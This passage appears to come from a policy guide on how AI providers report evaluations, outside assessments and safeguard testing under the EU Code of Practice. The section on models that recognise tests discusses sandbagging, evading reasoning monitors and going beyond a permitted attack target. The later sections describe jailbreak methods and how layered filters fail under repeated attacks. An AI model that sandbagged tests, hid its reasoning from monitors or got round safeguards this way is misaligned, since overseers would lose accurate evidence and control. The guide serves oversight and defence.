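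Raza and colleagues would attach an interval to every score using the bootstrap, a method in which a computer recalculates the score on many random resamples of the test items. Any such interval covers only sampling error, and it is accurate only if the tasks are a fair and independent sample. If Model A's 100 tasks were 20 tasks, each in five slightly different forms, the true uncertainty would be much larger. The interval also does not account for the possibility that better tools or prompts would have raised the score.

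A test with no successes must be interpreted with the same care. Suppose Model A also makes 60 attempts to take over a whole, well-defended network and fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^60. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 4.9%, so the result is compatible with a success rate of almost one in twenty. At that rate, an attacker could expect about 49 successes in 1,000 attempts. The developer can report that the success rate is probably below 4.9% under these conditions, but not that the model is unable to take over such a network. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 attempts without a success.

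The formula also shows how little an official can learn from five random samples. If a behaviour occurs in 10% of runs, the chance that at least one of the five shows it is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. For a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs, the chance is only 5%.

| Behaviour occurs in | Chance of seeing it in five samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of runs | 41% | 29 |
| 1% of runs | 5% | About 300 |

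Five samples are enough to see what the tasks look like and notice common faults, such as a scoring program that rejects correct answers, but too few for finding rare behaviour. The AI Office can ask for "a sufficiently large number" of further samples, and the table suggests how many to request. A concern about deception in 1% of runs would justify asking for 300 samples.

### What benchmarks can show

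A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with fixed scoring, so it is good for comparing models, versions and settings. It becomes less useful once models reach the top of the scale. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, for example, so the result doesn't show how much harder a task Astra could handle. A provider should report the benchmark's version, the number of items, the score's uncertainty interval and any checks for contamination. It should also explain how the tasks relate to the risk, because many well-known benchmarks have little to do with the risks in the Code.

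Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in *Bench-2-CoP*. They collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks. Five of these appear in AI companies' published reports, and the sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, is a newer set of expert-written questions. The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label which of the Code's capabilities and propensities each question tests, then checked its labels against those of human experts on 597 questions. Agreement was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

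| Capability or propensity in the Code | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of reliability | 36,258 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
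| Automating AI research | 0 |

On average, with each benchmark weighted equally, 61.6% of the relevant questions concern hallucination and 31.2% concern reliability. A question can have several labels, so these groups can overlap.

Prandi and colleagues also grouped the labels under the Code's four specified risks and found that 88.2% of the questions relate to harmful manipulation, 1.7% to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, 0.8% to cyber offence and 0.4% to loss of control. These percentages are less reliable than the raw counts. The manipulation figure consists almost entirely of questions on hallucination and bias, and the weapons figure includes only 17 questions on weapons capabilities. Most of the other questions in the weapons figure come from Humanity's Last Exam, where the labelling model classified 1,852 of 2,500 questions as testing a tendency to use capabilities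 harmfully. This is probably a labelling error, since the benchmark is an academic exam. If so, the benchmarks cover the Code's risks even less well than the percentages suggest.

The choice of benchmarks also limits the study. The researchers left out coding and mathematics tests, and their survey lists a SecureBio test, used by OpenAI and Anthropic, that is not among the six. They acknowledge that companies also run specialised and confidential tests. The study therefore gives good reason to reject a Model Report that relies on general benchmarks alone, but it is weak evidence about how thoroughly providers test in private.

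The more recent EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index, described in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026), uses benchmarks chosen to match the Code's four specified risks. It covers 18 models, tested in September 2026 on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. Each model got every item in its original form, in several rewordings and reframings, and inside a realistic scenario with invented documents and a chat history. The original form does not count towards the final score, because models may have seen it in training. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher means safer.

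The setting changed the results considerably, in both directions. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 72 on the original items and 52 in the scenarios, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 87 to 93. This supports the Code's requirement for comparisons across settings, since a provider that tested in only one could get a misleadingly high or low score.

Scores also depended on how responses were summarised, falling by 14 to 37 points when only the worst response to each item counted. Claude Sonnet 5 dropped from 88 to 73. Part of this fall is arithmetic. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of responding safely to each of five versions of an item, independently of the others. Its average score is 90, but the chance that it handles all five safely is 0.9^5, so its worst-case score is 59. The gap therefore does not prove that particular wordings defeat the model. The worst-case score is still relevant to misuse,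 because an attacker can try several wordings and needs only one to work.

Users of the index can also choose how much a model's capability should count against it. With a safety score *s*, a capability score *c* and a weight *w*, the result is *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*. A model with a safety score of 88 and a capability score of 60 gets 88 if *w* is 0, but 59 if *w* is 0.5. A provider that reports a combined score should both explain the weights and give the separate scores.

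The index has limits. Two language models graded the open-ended answers, and they agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other, but the human check on loss of control covered only five responses. A human rater reviewed a sample of 96 rewritten items and judged that 83% still tested the same harm, but only 67% of those on manipulation did. The most important limit is that the index mainly measures whether models go along with harmful requests. It does not measure whether the help they give would work, which Model A's developer needs to know to assign a risk tier.

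Providers can use a reporting standard to write up their results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin and colleagues, sets out 28 criteria in six categories for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, with examples of good reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to grade published reports, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) does for three reports from spring 2025. A good grade means that a report gives readers enough information to judge the test. A provider could earn one by clearly describing a weak test or a dangerous model. Model A's developer would have to adapt the criteria, because the first version covers only chemical and biological tests.

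### Agent tasks, red-teaming and human uplift studies

In an *agent task*, the model works towards a goal over many steps, for example by searching a network, trying an attack and changing its approach when the attack fails. This is closer to a real cyber-attack than answering questions is. Raza and colleagues recommend assessing the whole trajectory, including planning, tool use and recovery from errors. A model that completes nine of an attack's ten steps fails the task, but could still be very useful to someone who can do the tenth. The provider should report how far the model got, the tools and time limit it had, and any hints the testers gave.

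Someone also has to read the failed runs. If 12 of Model A's 58 failures had been caused by test software crashes, the proper score would be 42 of 88, or 48%, which is much closer to the tier. Appendix 3.4 therefore requires enough engineering support to find and fix software bugs and refusals that artificially lower a score.

*Red-teaming* is the least standardised method. Testers choose their own approach and change it as they learn, so they can find problems that no benchmark designer thought of. The Code requires some open-ended testing of this kind. Even a failure that testers produce only once shows that the model can fail in that way. The provider should describe how serious the failure is, how much skill and time it took to produce, and how often it recurs when testers repeat the same steps. If the provider fixes the problem, it should also report whether testers could get around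 the fix.

A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. The 4.9% limit from the earlier calculation does not apply to red-teaming, because the testers' attempts are not a random sample of what attackers will try. Sixty failed attempts with variations of one trick are little evidence of whether a different trick would work. The provider can only describe who the testers were, how many hours they spent, which version of the model they had and which approaches they tried. An official can then judge whether a determined attacker would probably do better. Tests of safeguards depend heavily on this kind of evidence.

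Unlike these methods, a *human uplift study* directly measures how much a model helps people, by comparing people who have the model with people who do not. Suppose Model A's developer randomly divides 40 computer science students into two groups of 20 and asks them to break into a practice network. Twelve succeed with Model A, and six succeed with only a search engine. The model appears to double the success rate, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about zero to more than 50 percentage points, so the study is too small to distinguish a large effect from almost none.

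The write-up of such a study should cover how the provider recruited and assigned the participants, what the comparison group could use, how long everyone had and how many dropped out. If the comparison group can use an older AI model, the study measures only what the new model adds, and a series of small additions could add up to a large one that no single study would show. External validity is also hard to establish, because student participants are not professional criminals and researchers cannot ask anyone to build a real weapon. They have to use harmless substitute tasks and explain why success at those predicts success at the real task.

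### Models that recognise tests

All of these methods rely on the assumption that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines that assumption. The model could hide its abilities (*sandbagging*), which would make a capability score too low, or behave better than usual, which would make a safety score too high. The Code treats deliberate under-performance in a test as a form of deception and requires elicitation techniques that minimise the risk of it.

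Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized when it was being tested. By September 2026, the same problem affected one of OpenAI's main safety claims for GPT-6 Astra. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards did so 48% of the time and that Astra never did.

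A forum post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, objects that the situation is contrived and easy to recognise as a test. In at least half of the runs, Astra discussed in its written reasoning how it would be graded. OpenAI calls this *metagaming*, and its definition covers any reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario, so the figure is not a direct measure of evaluation awareness. Still, the fall from 48% to zero may have occurred because Astra is more restrained than its predecessor or because it is better at recognising when restraint will earn a good grade.

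Six days after releasing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added the caution that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It advised readers to interpret the results alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, reports that the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, concludes that future Astra models will always detect when they are being tested unless OpenAI changes course. Two models released less than three months apart are weak evidence for "always", but the increase is worrying. The two findings also make each other harder to interpret. Evaluators usually detect awareness by reading the model's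 reasoning, so fewer mentions of tests, like the fewer mentions of shortcuts in Google's training run, may only mean that the model is hiding more.

This problem mostly doesn't affect high capability scores. A model that completes a hacking task has shown that it can, whatever it believed about the situation. The objection therefore doesn't weaken OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Low scores are more doubtful. GPT-6.2's results fell slightly on one set of biology tests, and Mowshowitz worries that this reflects sandbagging, although he doubts that the model deserves the "Critical" label for biology. An official should look hardest for evaluation awareness where the provider argues that a model has not reached a tier.

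A provider cannot remove the problem of models behaving differently when they suspect a test, but it can give the AI Office a better idea of its size. It can start by reporting how often the model mentioned being tested, how the provider detected these mentions, and the results with and without them. Suppose Model A has the opportunity to attack a system outside its permitted target in each of 200 runs. It mentions a test in 120 runs and never attacks in those, but it attacks in 4 of the other 80. The attack rate is 2% overall and 5% in runs without a mention. The 5% figure is probably the better guide to real use, though it may still be too low if the model sometimes suspects a test without mentioning it.

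More realistic tests also help. The GPT-6 Astra card includes a forecast of misbehaviour based on a simulation of how OpenAI's staff use Codex, the company's coding agent. Tasks taken from ordinary work should be harder to recognise as tests than invented emergencies, although a model may still notice differences from real use.

For capability tests, the provider can fine-tune the model on similar tasks, which may bring out abilities that the model would otherwise hold back. The provider can also compare the score with one predicted from earlier models and the amount of training. If Model A did worse at hacking than its predecessor while improving at all other programming, its developer would have to explain why. If doubt remains, the Code requires the provider to account for possible under-elicitation in the safety margin.

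## Including the findings of outside evaluators

A provider testing its own model has a reason to stop once the score looks reassuring. An outside evaluator can check whether the score is low because the model lacks the ability or because the provider's testers did not try hard enough. Suppose Model A's provider gives an outside team the same 100 hacking tasks that its own staff used. With the outside team's tools and prompts, the model solves 51 tasks, up from 42 in the provider's own tests.

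If the two teams had used different tasks, a nine-point gap could easily be chance, since the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −5 to +23 percentage points. Because the tasks are the same, an official can compare the results task by task. Suppose the model solved 40 tasks for both teams, 2 only for the developer and 11 only for the outside team. If the two set-ups were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The outside team's set-up therefore probably got better performance from the model, and its 51% score is just above the 50% tier that the developer thought Model A had not reached.

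The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, acknowledges these benefits. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says that outside assessments may help to confirm safety claims, make methods more independent and add expertise. The Forum describes them as something to use "where appropriate", whereas the Code makes them the default.

### When the Code requires an outside evaluation

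Under Appendix 3.5 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, qualified independent external evaluators must test the model in addition to the provider's own staff. The requirement applies to each systemic risk, so a hacking specialist's test of Model A does not cover biological weapons or manipulation. There are two exceptions:

- The model counts as similarly safe or safer than a reference model for that risk.
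- The provider failed to appoint a qualified evaluator even though it started looking early and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. The Code's example of such a search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days.

A provider that uses the second exception must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. For instance, Model A's developer might require a score further below the 50% tier before concluding that the model has not reached it.

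The second exception is open to abuse because the Code sets no minimum terms for the offer. A provider could advertise a low fee, two weeks of testing and a contract that bans publication, and then report that nobody suitable applied. The AI Office could guard against this by asking for the text and dates of the call and the reason for rejecting each applicant. Smaller companies that have real difficulty can contact the Office, which may provide support or resources.

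Under Measure 7.4, a provider that used an outside evaluator must include any available reports from that evaluator in the Model Report and explain its choice of evaluator using the Code's qualification criteria. A provider that used none must justify which exception applied. Both must include any available reports from independent security reviews. Including a report does not imply that the provider endorses it, so Model A's developer can attach the outside team's result and argue against it in the same document.

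The wording leaves a gap because the duty to justify an absence applies if "no independent external evaluator was involved", without reference to a particular risk. A provider that hired an external evaluator for cyber offence but none for manipulation could argue that it only has to explain the cyber appointment. That reading fits badly with Appendix 3.5, which sets the requirement for each risk, and a careful provider would give its reasons for each risk separately.

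### Whom to appoint

An evaluator is qualified under the Code if it has significant expertise in the risk, is skilled and experienced in testing models, and has appropriate information security. It must also have agreed to protect any commercially confidential information it needs to access. A negative result is stronger evidence when the evaluator has expertise in the risk. A team that knows language models but has never broken into a company network may not notice that Model A was one ordinary step from succeeding.

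Independence is harder to judge. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes it as freedom from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. An evaluator that the provider partly owns would clearly fail, but it is less clear whether one that gets 60% of its income from one provider would pass.

The AI Office is working on a system for scoring evaluators on qualification and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations at an online workshop on 15 July 2026. They gave positive feedback but also raised questions and concerns, and suggested clarifications to the scoring system and criteria for financial and management independence. The Office published its responses on 21 October and described them as its current views, which may change. According to the European Commission's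 *Call for participants* (2026), the workshop concerned evaluators that providers engage, not the experts whom the Commission may appoint itself.

Because the scoring may change, a provider should explain its choice of evaluator with facts that an official could score later, rather than with a description such as "a leading independent laboratory", which would give the Office almost no information. For Model A, the useful facts would include the fee, its share of the evaluator's income, any other business between the two organisations, and which of the evaluator's staff used to work for the developer.

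### Access and testing time

Outside evaluators must get adequate access, information, time and resources, under the same appendix that applies to internal teams. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access and information and little time, and criticises the Code for not specifying what "appropriate" access means in practice.

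Access matters most when the evaluator finds nothing. If someone breaks through Model A's safeguards using only the public chat version, the result stands. If they fail, the value of the result depends on what they had to work with:

| What the evaluator gets | What it can test | What the model's failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Public chat version | Whether safeguards stop the attacks it tries | Little about ability, because the model may be refusing |
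| Version with the fewest safeguards | What the model can do with the evaluator's tools and prompts | The model may lack the ability, or the evaluator may have missed a better method |
| The model's written reasoning as well | Whether the model noticed the test or held back | Deliberate under-performance is less likely if the reasoning shows a real attempt |
| Fine-tuning and the model's internal states as well | Abilities that prompts alone do not bring out | The best evidence of inability, within the limits of the tasks and time |

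Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, stress that evaluators need to understand a model's internals to uncover hidden risks. ("Black-box" testers see only what goes in and what comes out.)

Deeper access also creates more opportunities for theft. The Code therefore allows for background checks on outsiders who might be able to read or change unreleased parameters. A provider could use security as an excuse to refuse access, so the report should list any access the evaluator asked for and did not get. An evaluator can often do the sensitive work on the provider's own machines, which makes a complete refusal harder to justify.

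The Code's benchmark of 20 business days covers designing or adapting the tests, fixing bugs, running the tests and analysing the results. A new method may need longer. The Code also requires enough computing power for parallel runs and re-runs. Model A's 100 tasks have a four-hour limit each, so an evaluator that can run only one at a time may need 400 hours, or almost 17 days around the clock, which would leave little of the four weeks for repeats.

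A provider has to start arranging outside evaluation early, because a 20-day public call followed by 20 days of testing takes eight weeks, not counting time for contracts, background checks or a response to the findings. The final version of a model is often not ready that far before release. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account by the British government's AI testing body, describes the option of doing most of the testing on an earlier "proxy" model that is similar enough to the final one, though how to define "similar enough" was still an open question. Model A's evaluator could reduce the problem by repeating 30 randomly chosen tasks on the final version, although a sample that small would reveal only a large change.

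The provider may not store or analyse the evaluator's inputs and outputs without express permission. Otherwise it could train the model on the test questions, or add a filter that blocks those particular attacks and little else. Because of this rule, the provider may have no copies of the random samples it needs from each relevant test for the Model Report. The contract should therefore specify who will supply them.

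### Control over the findings

Under Measure 7.4, evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, and the provider includes their reports in the Model Report as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. The provider negotiates some of those obligations itself, so it could write a contract that keeps an unwelcome report out.

Letting the provider choose which report to pass on could greatly increase the chance that the AI Office isn't told about a serious flaw. Suppose Model A has such a flaw, and each of three evaluators independently has a 30% chance of missing it. If the Office gets all three reports, the chance that none of them mentions the flaw is 0.3^3, or about 3%. If the provider is allowed to pass on only the most favourable report, the chance that the Office gets one that doesn't mention the flaw is 1 − 0.7^3, or about 66%. Hiring more evaluators would raise that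 chance further, making the file less reliable.

The Code partly guards against this by requiring the provider to separately report all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks. On a natural reading, that includes results from outside evaluators whose own reports are confidential. The provider should also list every evaluator it engaged, including any that left early or produced no report.

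An evaluator's report is most useful when it also states the evaluation's limits. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's ISED, asks evaluators to give enough context for readers to judge how far the results generalise. Model A's outside team might write that it had access to the helpful-only version and its written reasoning for 20 business days but could not fine-tune the model. It could then report 51 solved tasks and add that it had not established what a criminal group could do with a stolen copy. From this, an official would know which of the developer's risk scenarios still lacked outside evidence.

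The provider can describe the evaluator's access and resources itself, or arrange for the evaluator to send this information directly to the AI Office when the provider submits the Model Report. Sending it directly makes the findings easier to trust. A provider might write that the evaluator had the helpful-only version during a 20-day test, but omit that the evaluator only received it on day 14. The evaluator has less reason to omit this, since the delay explains the weaknesses of its work. But the Code's provision for direct submission covers only access and resources, so a provider that wants the findings to be fully trusted should also let the evaluator send its complete report.

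### Evaluators inside the company

Tests of a finished model show little about how its developer uses it internally. In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies committed to *embedded evaluation*, in which outside evaluators get access similar to an employee's to internal models, systems, staff and documents for a longer period.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends starting with how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what security controls and permissions apply to them, and whether its models are aligned, meaning they behave as their developers intend. It calls for continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least quarterly and clear routes for escalating concerns. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, would have evaluators try to verify or disprove the developer's own safety claims. That would suit a Model Report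 well, because its reasons for proceeding already consist of such claims. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that the exercise "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations. The letter asks companies to use several evaluators with different expertise and to let them report how their conclusions differ. It also asks companies to give evaluators the same access as senior staff who do comparable work, with exceptions for customers' data, and to let them publish their findings with only temporary redactions, for a short list of reasons such as security and privacy.

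The AI Office will hold a workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks which internal records evaluators should see, on what grounds a provider may redact or delay a report, and whether the report should say if redactions affect its conclusions. It lists advance notice of new training methods as one possible form of access. Evaluators could then check early whether a method might make the model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour.

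Embedded evaluation probably cannot replace the tests under Appendix 3.5. An evaluator might spend six months checking how Model A's developer monitors its agents and never measure whether the model can break into a company. The letter's signatories also describe embedded evaluation as a complement to other outside scrutiny.

### Who pays the evaluator and who can talk to it

Even an evaluator with excellent access has a reason to please the provider, which selects it, often pays it, and decides whether to invite it back. Evaluators have tried to limit this problem themselves. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the AI Evaluator Forum issued AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations, in December 2025. Transluce, an evaluation organisation, founded and chairs the Forum. The Forum's later letter allows evaluators to accept ordinary fees, but not payment that depends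 on the findings. It also rules out ownership or governance by an AI company and other significant business with one.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 has large loopholes. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly ban control by one, and it allows donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. It also cannot stop a company from using future access as leverage. In an invented example, a man leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and founds an evaluation organisation with money from the company's investor. During the evaluation, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary.

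The Forum's members also have ties to each other and to the industry. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that a METR board member was previously an adviser at Transluce, and that the head of another member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Such ties are evidence of an incentive, but they don't show that an evaluator's findings are wrong. Few people know how to test the most advanced models, and many of them learned at AI companies, so excluding everyone with such ties would leave less qualified evaluators. The objection about future access is harder to answer, because it applies even to evaluators without these ties.

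Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that leading AI companies pay into a common fund instead of each paying its own evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum would convene the founding members and supply the first money. An evaluator would then not lose its income by criticising one company. But the companies would still control access to their models, and the Forum is their own association, so the fund would need independent managers.

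Government testers do not need the provider's money. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can test models itself or appoint experts to do so. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has also proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies. Publicly funded testers would still need cooperation from the company's staff, who know which tests went badly and where the relevant records are.

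A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 concerned cooperation with outside evaluators. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, gives both sides' accounts of what followed. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company denied that it dismissed them over safety concerns or for speaking out, and did not give more specific reasons.

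Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he had been told he was fired because of the way he communicated with it. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said that Balesni had carefully removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety above its near-term interests. The researchers also feared that OpenAI's statements about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

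It is unclear from the public evidence who is right. A company can have good reasons to punish a leak of sensitive information, even to an evaluator it invited. But whether or not the punishment was justified, other employees who do not know exactly what the three did wrong may decide that it is safer to tell an evaluator as little as possible.

The existing protections do not clearly cover employees who talk to outside evaluators. The Code counts it as a sign of a healthy risk culture when a provider does not retaliate against people who give "competent authorities" information about systemic risks. METR is not an authority, so an employee who talks to it probably falls outside that wording. The Forum's letter calls for "candid and direct one-on-one communication with relevant staff", but its condition on retaliation protects the evaluators and does not mention the staff.

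A provider could close this gap by agreeing on written rules with the evaluator before the work starts. The rules would cover what staff may share, whom they should ask when in doubt, and how they are protected if they follow the rules. The provider could attach them to its description of the evaluator's access in the Model Report. An official who read that Model A's evaluator had "access to staff" would then know whether those staff had been free to answer.

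## Describing safety and security mitigations

Model A's developer could truthfully write that the chat version has refusal training, an output filter and staff who watch for misuse. An official reading that list would know which safeguards the developer uses, but not whether a determined criminal could get past them. Measure 7.3 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* therefore requires the provider to describe every safety mitigation, explain how each one meets the requirements of Measure 5.1, and state its limitations.

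Measure 5.1 requires mitigations to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", given how the provider releases the model. The Code's two examples of such pressure are *jailbreaking*, which means getting past a model's safeguards with unusual prompts, and fine-tuning attacks, which remove the safeguards through further training. How well a safeguard works can vary greatly between versions of a model. Refusal training gives Model A's chat version some protection because its users cannot retrain the model, but it does little against someone with a stolen copy. For the version for security companies, the main safeguard is vetting customers. To show that the vetting works, the developer could have testers apply as invented companies and report how many got an account.

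Every safeguard has limits, so a report that lists none is probably incomplete. For example, according to the Code, training on instances of bad behaviour can make that behaviour harder to spot later. Similarly, the model in Google's training run mentioned fewer of its shortcuts. An output filter may miss harmful help that a user collects over several conversations, and it may also block harmless work.

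### Comparing the risk with and without mitigations

Providers must compare the risk with mitigations in place to the risk from the fully elicited model, which shows how much they rely on their mitigations. Under Appendix 3.3, the more a provider relies on its mitigations, the more thoroughly it must test them. Model A's helpful-only version solved 42 of the 100 hacking tasks in the developer's tests and 51 in the outside team's, so limiting the risk depends heavily on the safeguards. If it had solved only 2, a jailbreak would give an attacker little extra help, and light testing would be enough.

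Comparing those scores with the 6 tasks that the chat version solved isn't enough, because nobody tried to get past the safeguards in that test and its result covers only ordinary use. The developer also needs to test the chat version under attack. Theft of the parameters is a separate case, because only the security mitigations can prevent it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows one way to make the comparison. The two are the same model, but Fable is on general sale with strict cyber safeguards, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is limited to vetted users. Anthropic tested hacking ability with the safeguards off, and Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit in 245 of 250 trials on an outdated version of Firefox. Fable's safeguards screen all traffic with a probe that reads the model's internal activity, and a second AI model checks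 whatever the probe flags. Most blocked requests go to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Because the safeguards triggered consistently in the hacking tests, Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8.

That conclusion is convincing for users who do not try to hide what they want. It does not show how much Fable 5.1 helps people who attack its safeguards, which Anthropic tested separately.

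### Reporting attacks on the safeguards

Appendix 3.3 requires providers to test their safety mitigations under attack with at least state-of-the-art techniques. They have to consider whether the mitigations work as planned, whether anyone has got round them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. As with other red-teaming, the result needs a description of the attackers and their resources. For Model A's chat version, the entries might look like this:

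| Item | Attack on Model A's chat version |
|---|---|
| Attackers | Four professional security testers with experience of jailbreaking |
| Effort | 300 hours over three weeks; 1,000 separate attempts |
| Access | Public chat interface, with a new account whenever the developer suspended one |
| Success | The answer completes a step of an attack on a practice network, and a second tester confirms that it works |
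| Result | 20 attempts succeeded |
| Fix and retest | The developer retrained the filter. All 20 successful attempts then failed, but a new team succeeded in 8 of 1,000 new attempts |

A test's result can depend on what counts as success. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1, sent more than 6,500 requests and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the records and found that one of the 11 was ordinary defensive work, which its policy permits. In the other ten, the testers had collected useful material through requests that each looked harmless. Six of those sessions produced no working exploit, and four produced one only with the help of a weaker model. The test therefore found ten breaks if success means collecting useful material, four if it means producing a working exploit, and none if the exploit must be made with Fable alone.

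Anthropic emphasises that nobody produced an exploit with Fable alone. It also expects that weaker models would have done about as well without Fable, but the system card reports no test of this. A simple test would have been to give the weaker model the same four tasks on its own, and a provider that makes this argument in a Model Report should include such a test.

It also helps to say how serious each success was. In a post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic proposes a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks that runs from 0 to 4, where each level is several times more serious than the one below. The rating depends on four things:

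- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools;
- how many different attack tasks it works on;
- how much human effort an attack still takes;
- how easily attackers can find the technique.

The company may raise the calculated rating but not lower it. The September system card reports no evidence of a jailbreak rated "critical", the top level. Testers may still have found some at the level below, so a Model Report should give the number of jailbreaks found at each level.

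The first criterion can also hide growth in what attackers can do. In Anthropic's illustration, a jailbreak that made a model find the Log4Shell vulnerability would have been severe in December 2021 but would rate 0 today, because every scanner now detects that vulnerability. This makes sense for a single known flaw, but if all companies' models improve at hacking at the same time, a jailbreak could give attackers more help each year and still get the same rating. The provider should therefore also report what the jailbreak would let an attacker do.

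### How layers of safeguards combine

Most providers use several safeguards, so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose Model A's refusal training failed in 50 of the 1,000 attempts (5%) and its output filter failed in 100 of the same attempts (10%). A refusal contains nothing harmful for the filter to catch, so the testers also ran each attempt on the helpful-only version and passed its answers through the filter.

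Multiplying these two rates gives the share of attempts that get past both safeguards only if the failures are independent. In that case, the share would be 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5%. But the two safeguards may well share a weakness, for example because the developer trained both on the same collection of harmful requests. If the filter misses every harmful answer that the refusal training lets through, 5% of attempts succeed, ten times as many. In Model A's test, 20 of the 1,000 attempts, or 2%, got past both. The developer had to count these joint failures because it could not calculate their number from the separate rates.

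Attackers can also try more than once. If the tries are independent and each has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is 1 − 0.995^200, or 63%.

| Joint failure rate | 10 tries | 50 tries | 200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (independent failures) | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 2% (measured) | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 5% (complete overlap) | 40% | 92% | More than 99.9% |

A provider should therefore report the joint failure rate together with the number of tries an attacker can expect to get. If Model A's developer suspends accounts after 10 blocked requests, the first column applies to an attacker with a single account, and the last column to one who can easily open 20. How quickly the developer notices suspicious accounts, and how hard it is to open a new account, may matter as much as the filter's quality.

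Real jailbreak attempts are rarely independent. An average success rate of 2% could mean that every prompt has a small chance of working, or that one prompt in fifty works every time. The second case is much worse, because the person who finds that prompt can reuse and share it. Testers can distinguish the two by rerunning each successful prompt, say, 20 times. They should also try each one on other tasks, because the most dangerous jailbreaks are *universal* ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour.

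Published attack success rates are easy to misread without the number of tries. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that Anthropic's automated attacker succeeded in 5.4% of its attacks on Fable 5, compared with 56.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Each attack could last 400 turns, and the attacker could backtrack and try something else when it was blocked. If tries were independent, 5.4% per attack would mean about 0.014% per turn, and an attacker who repeated the whole 400-turn attack 20 times would have about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic cautioned that most of the tasks were simple, and that it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic ones.

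For the September system card, Anthropic removed two of the tasks, added seven and upgraded the model that checks for cheating. It then re-ran the test on three earlier models as well as Fable 5.1 to keep the results comparable. A provider that changes a test between Model Reports should also re-run it on earlier models, because otherwise an official cannot tell whether the safeguards improved or the test became easier.

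### Fixing and retesting

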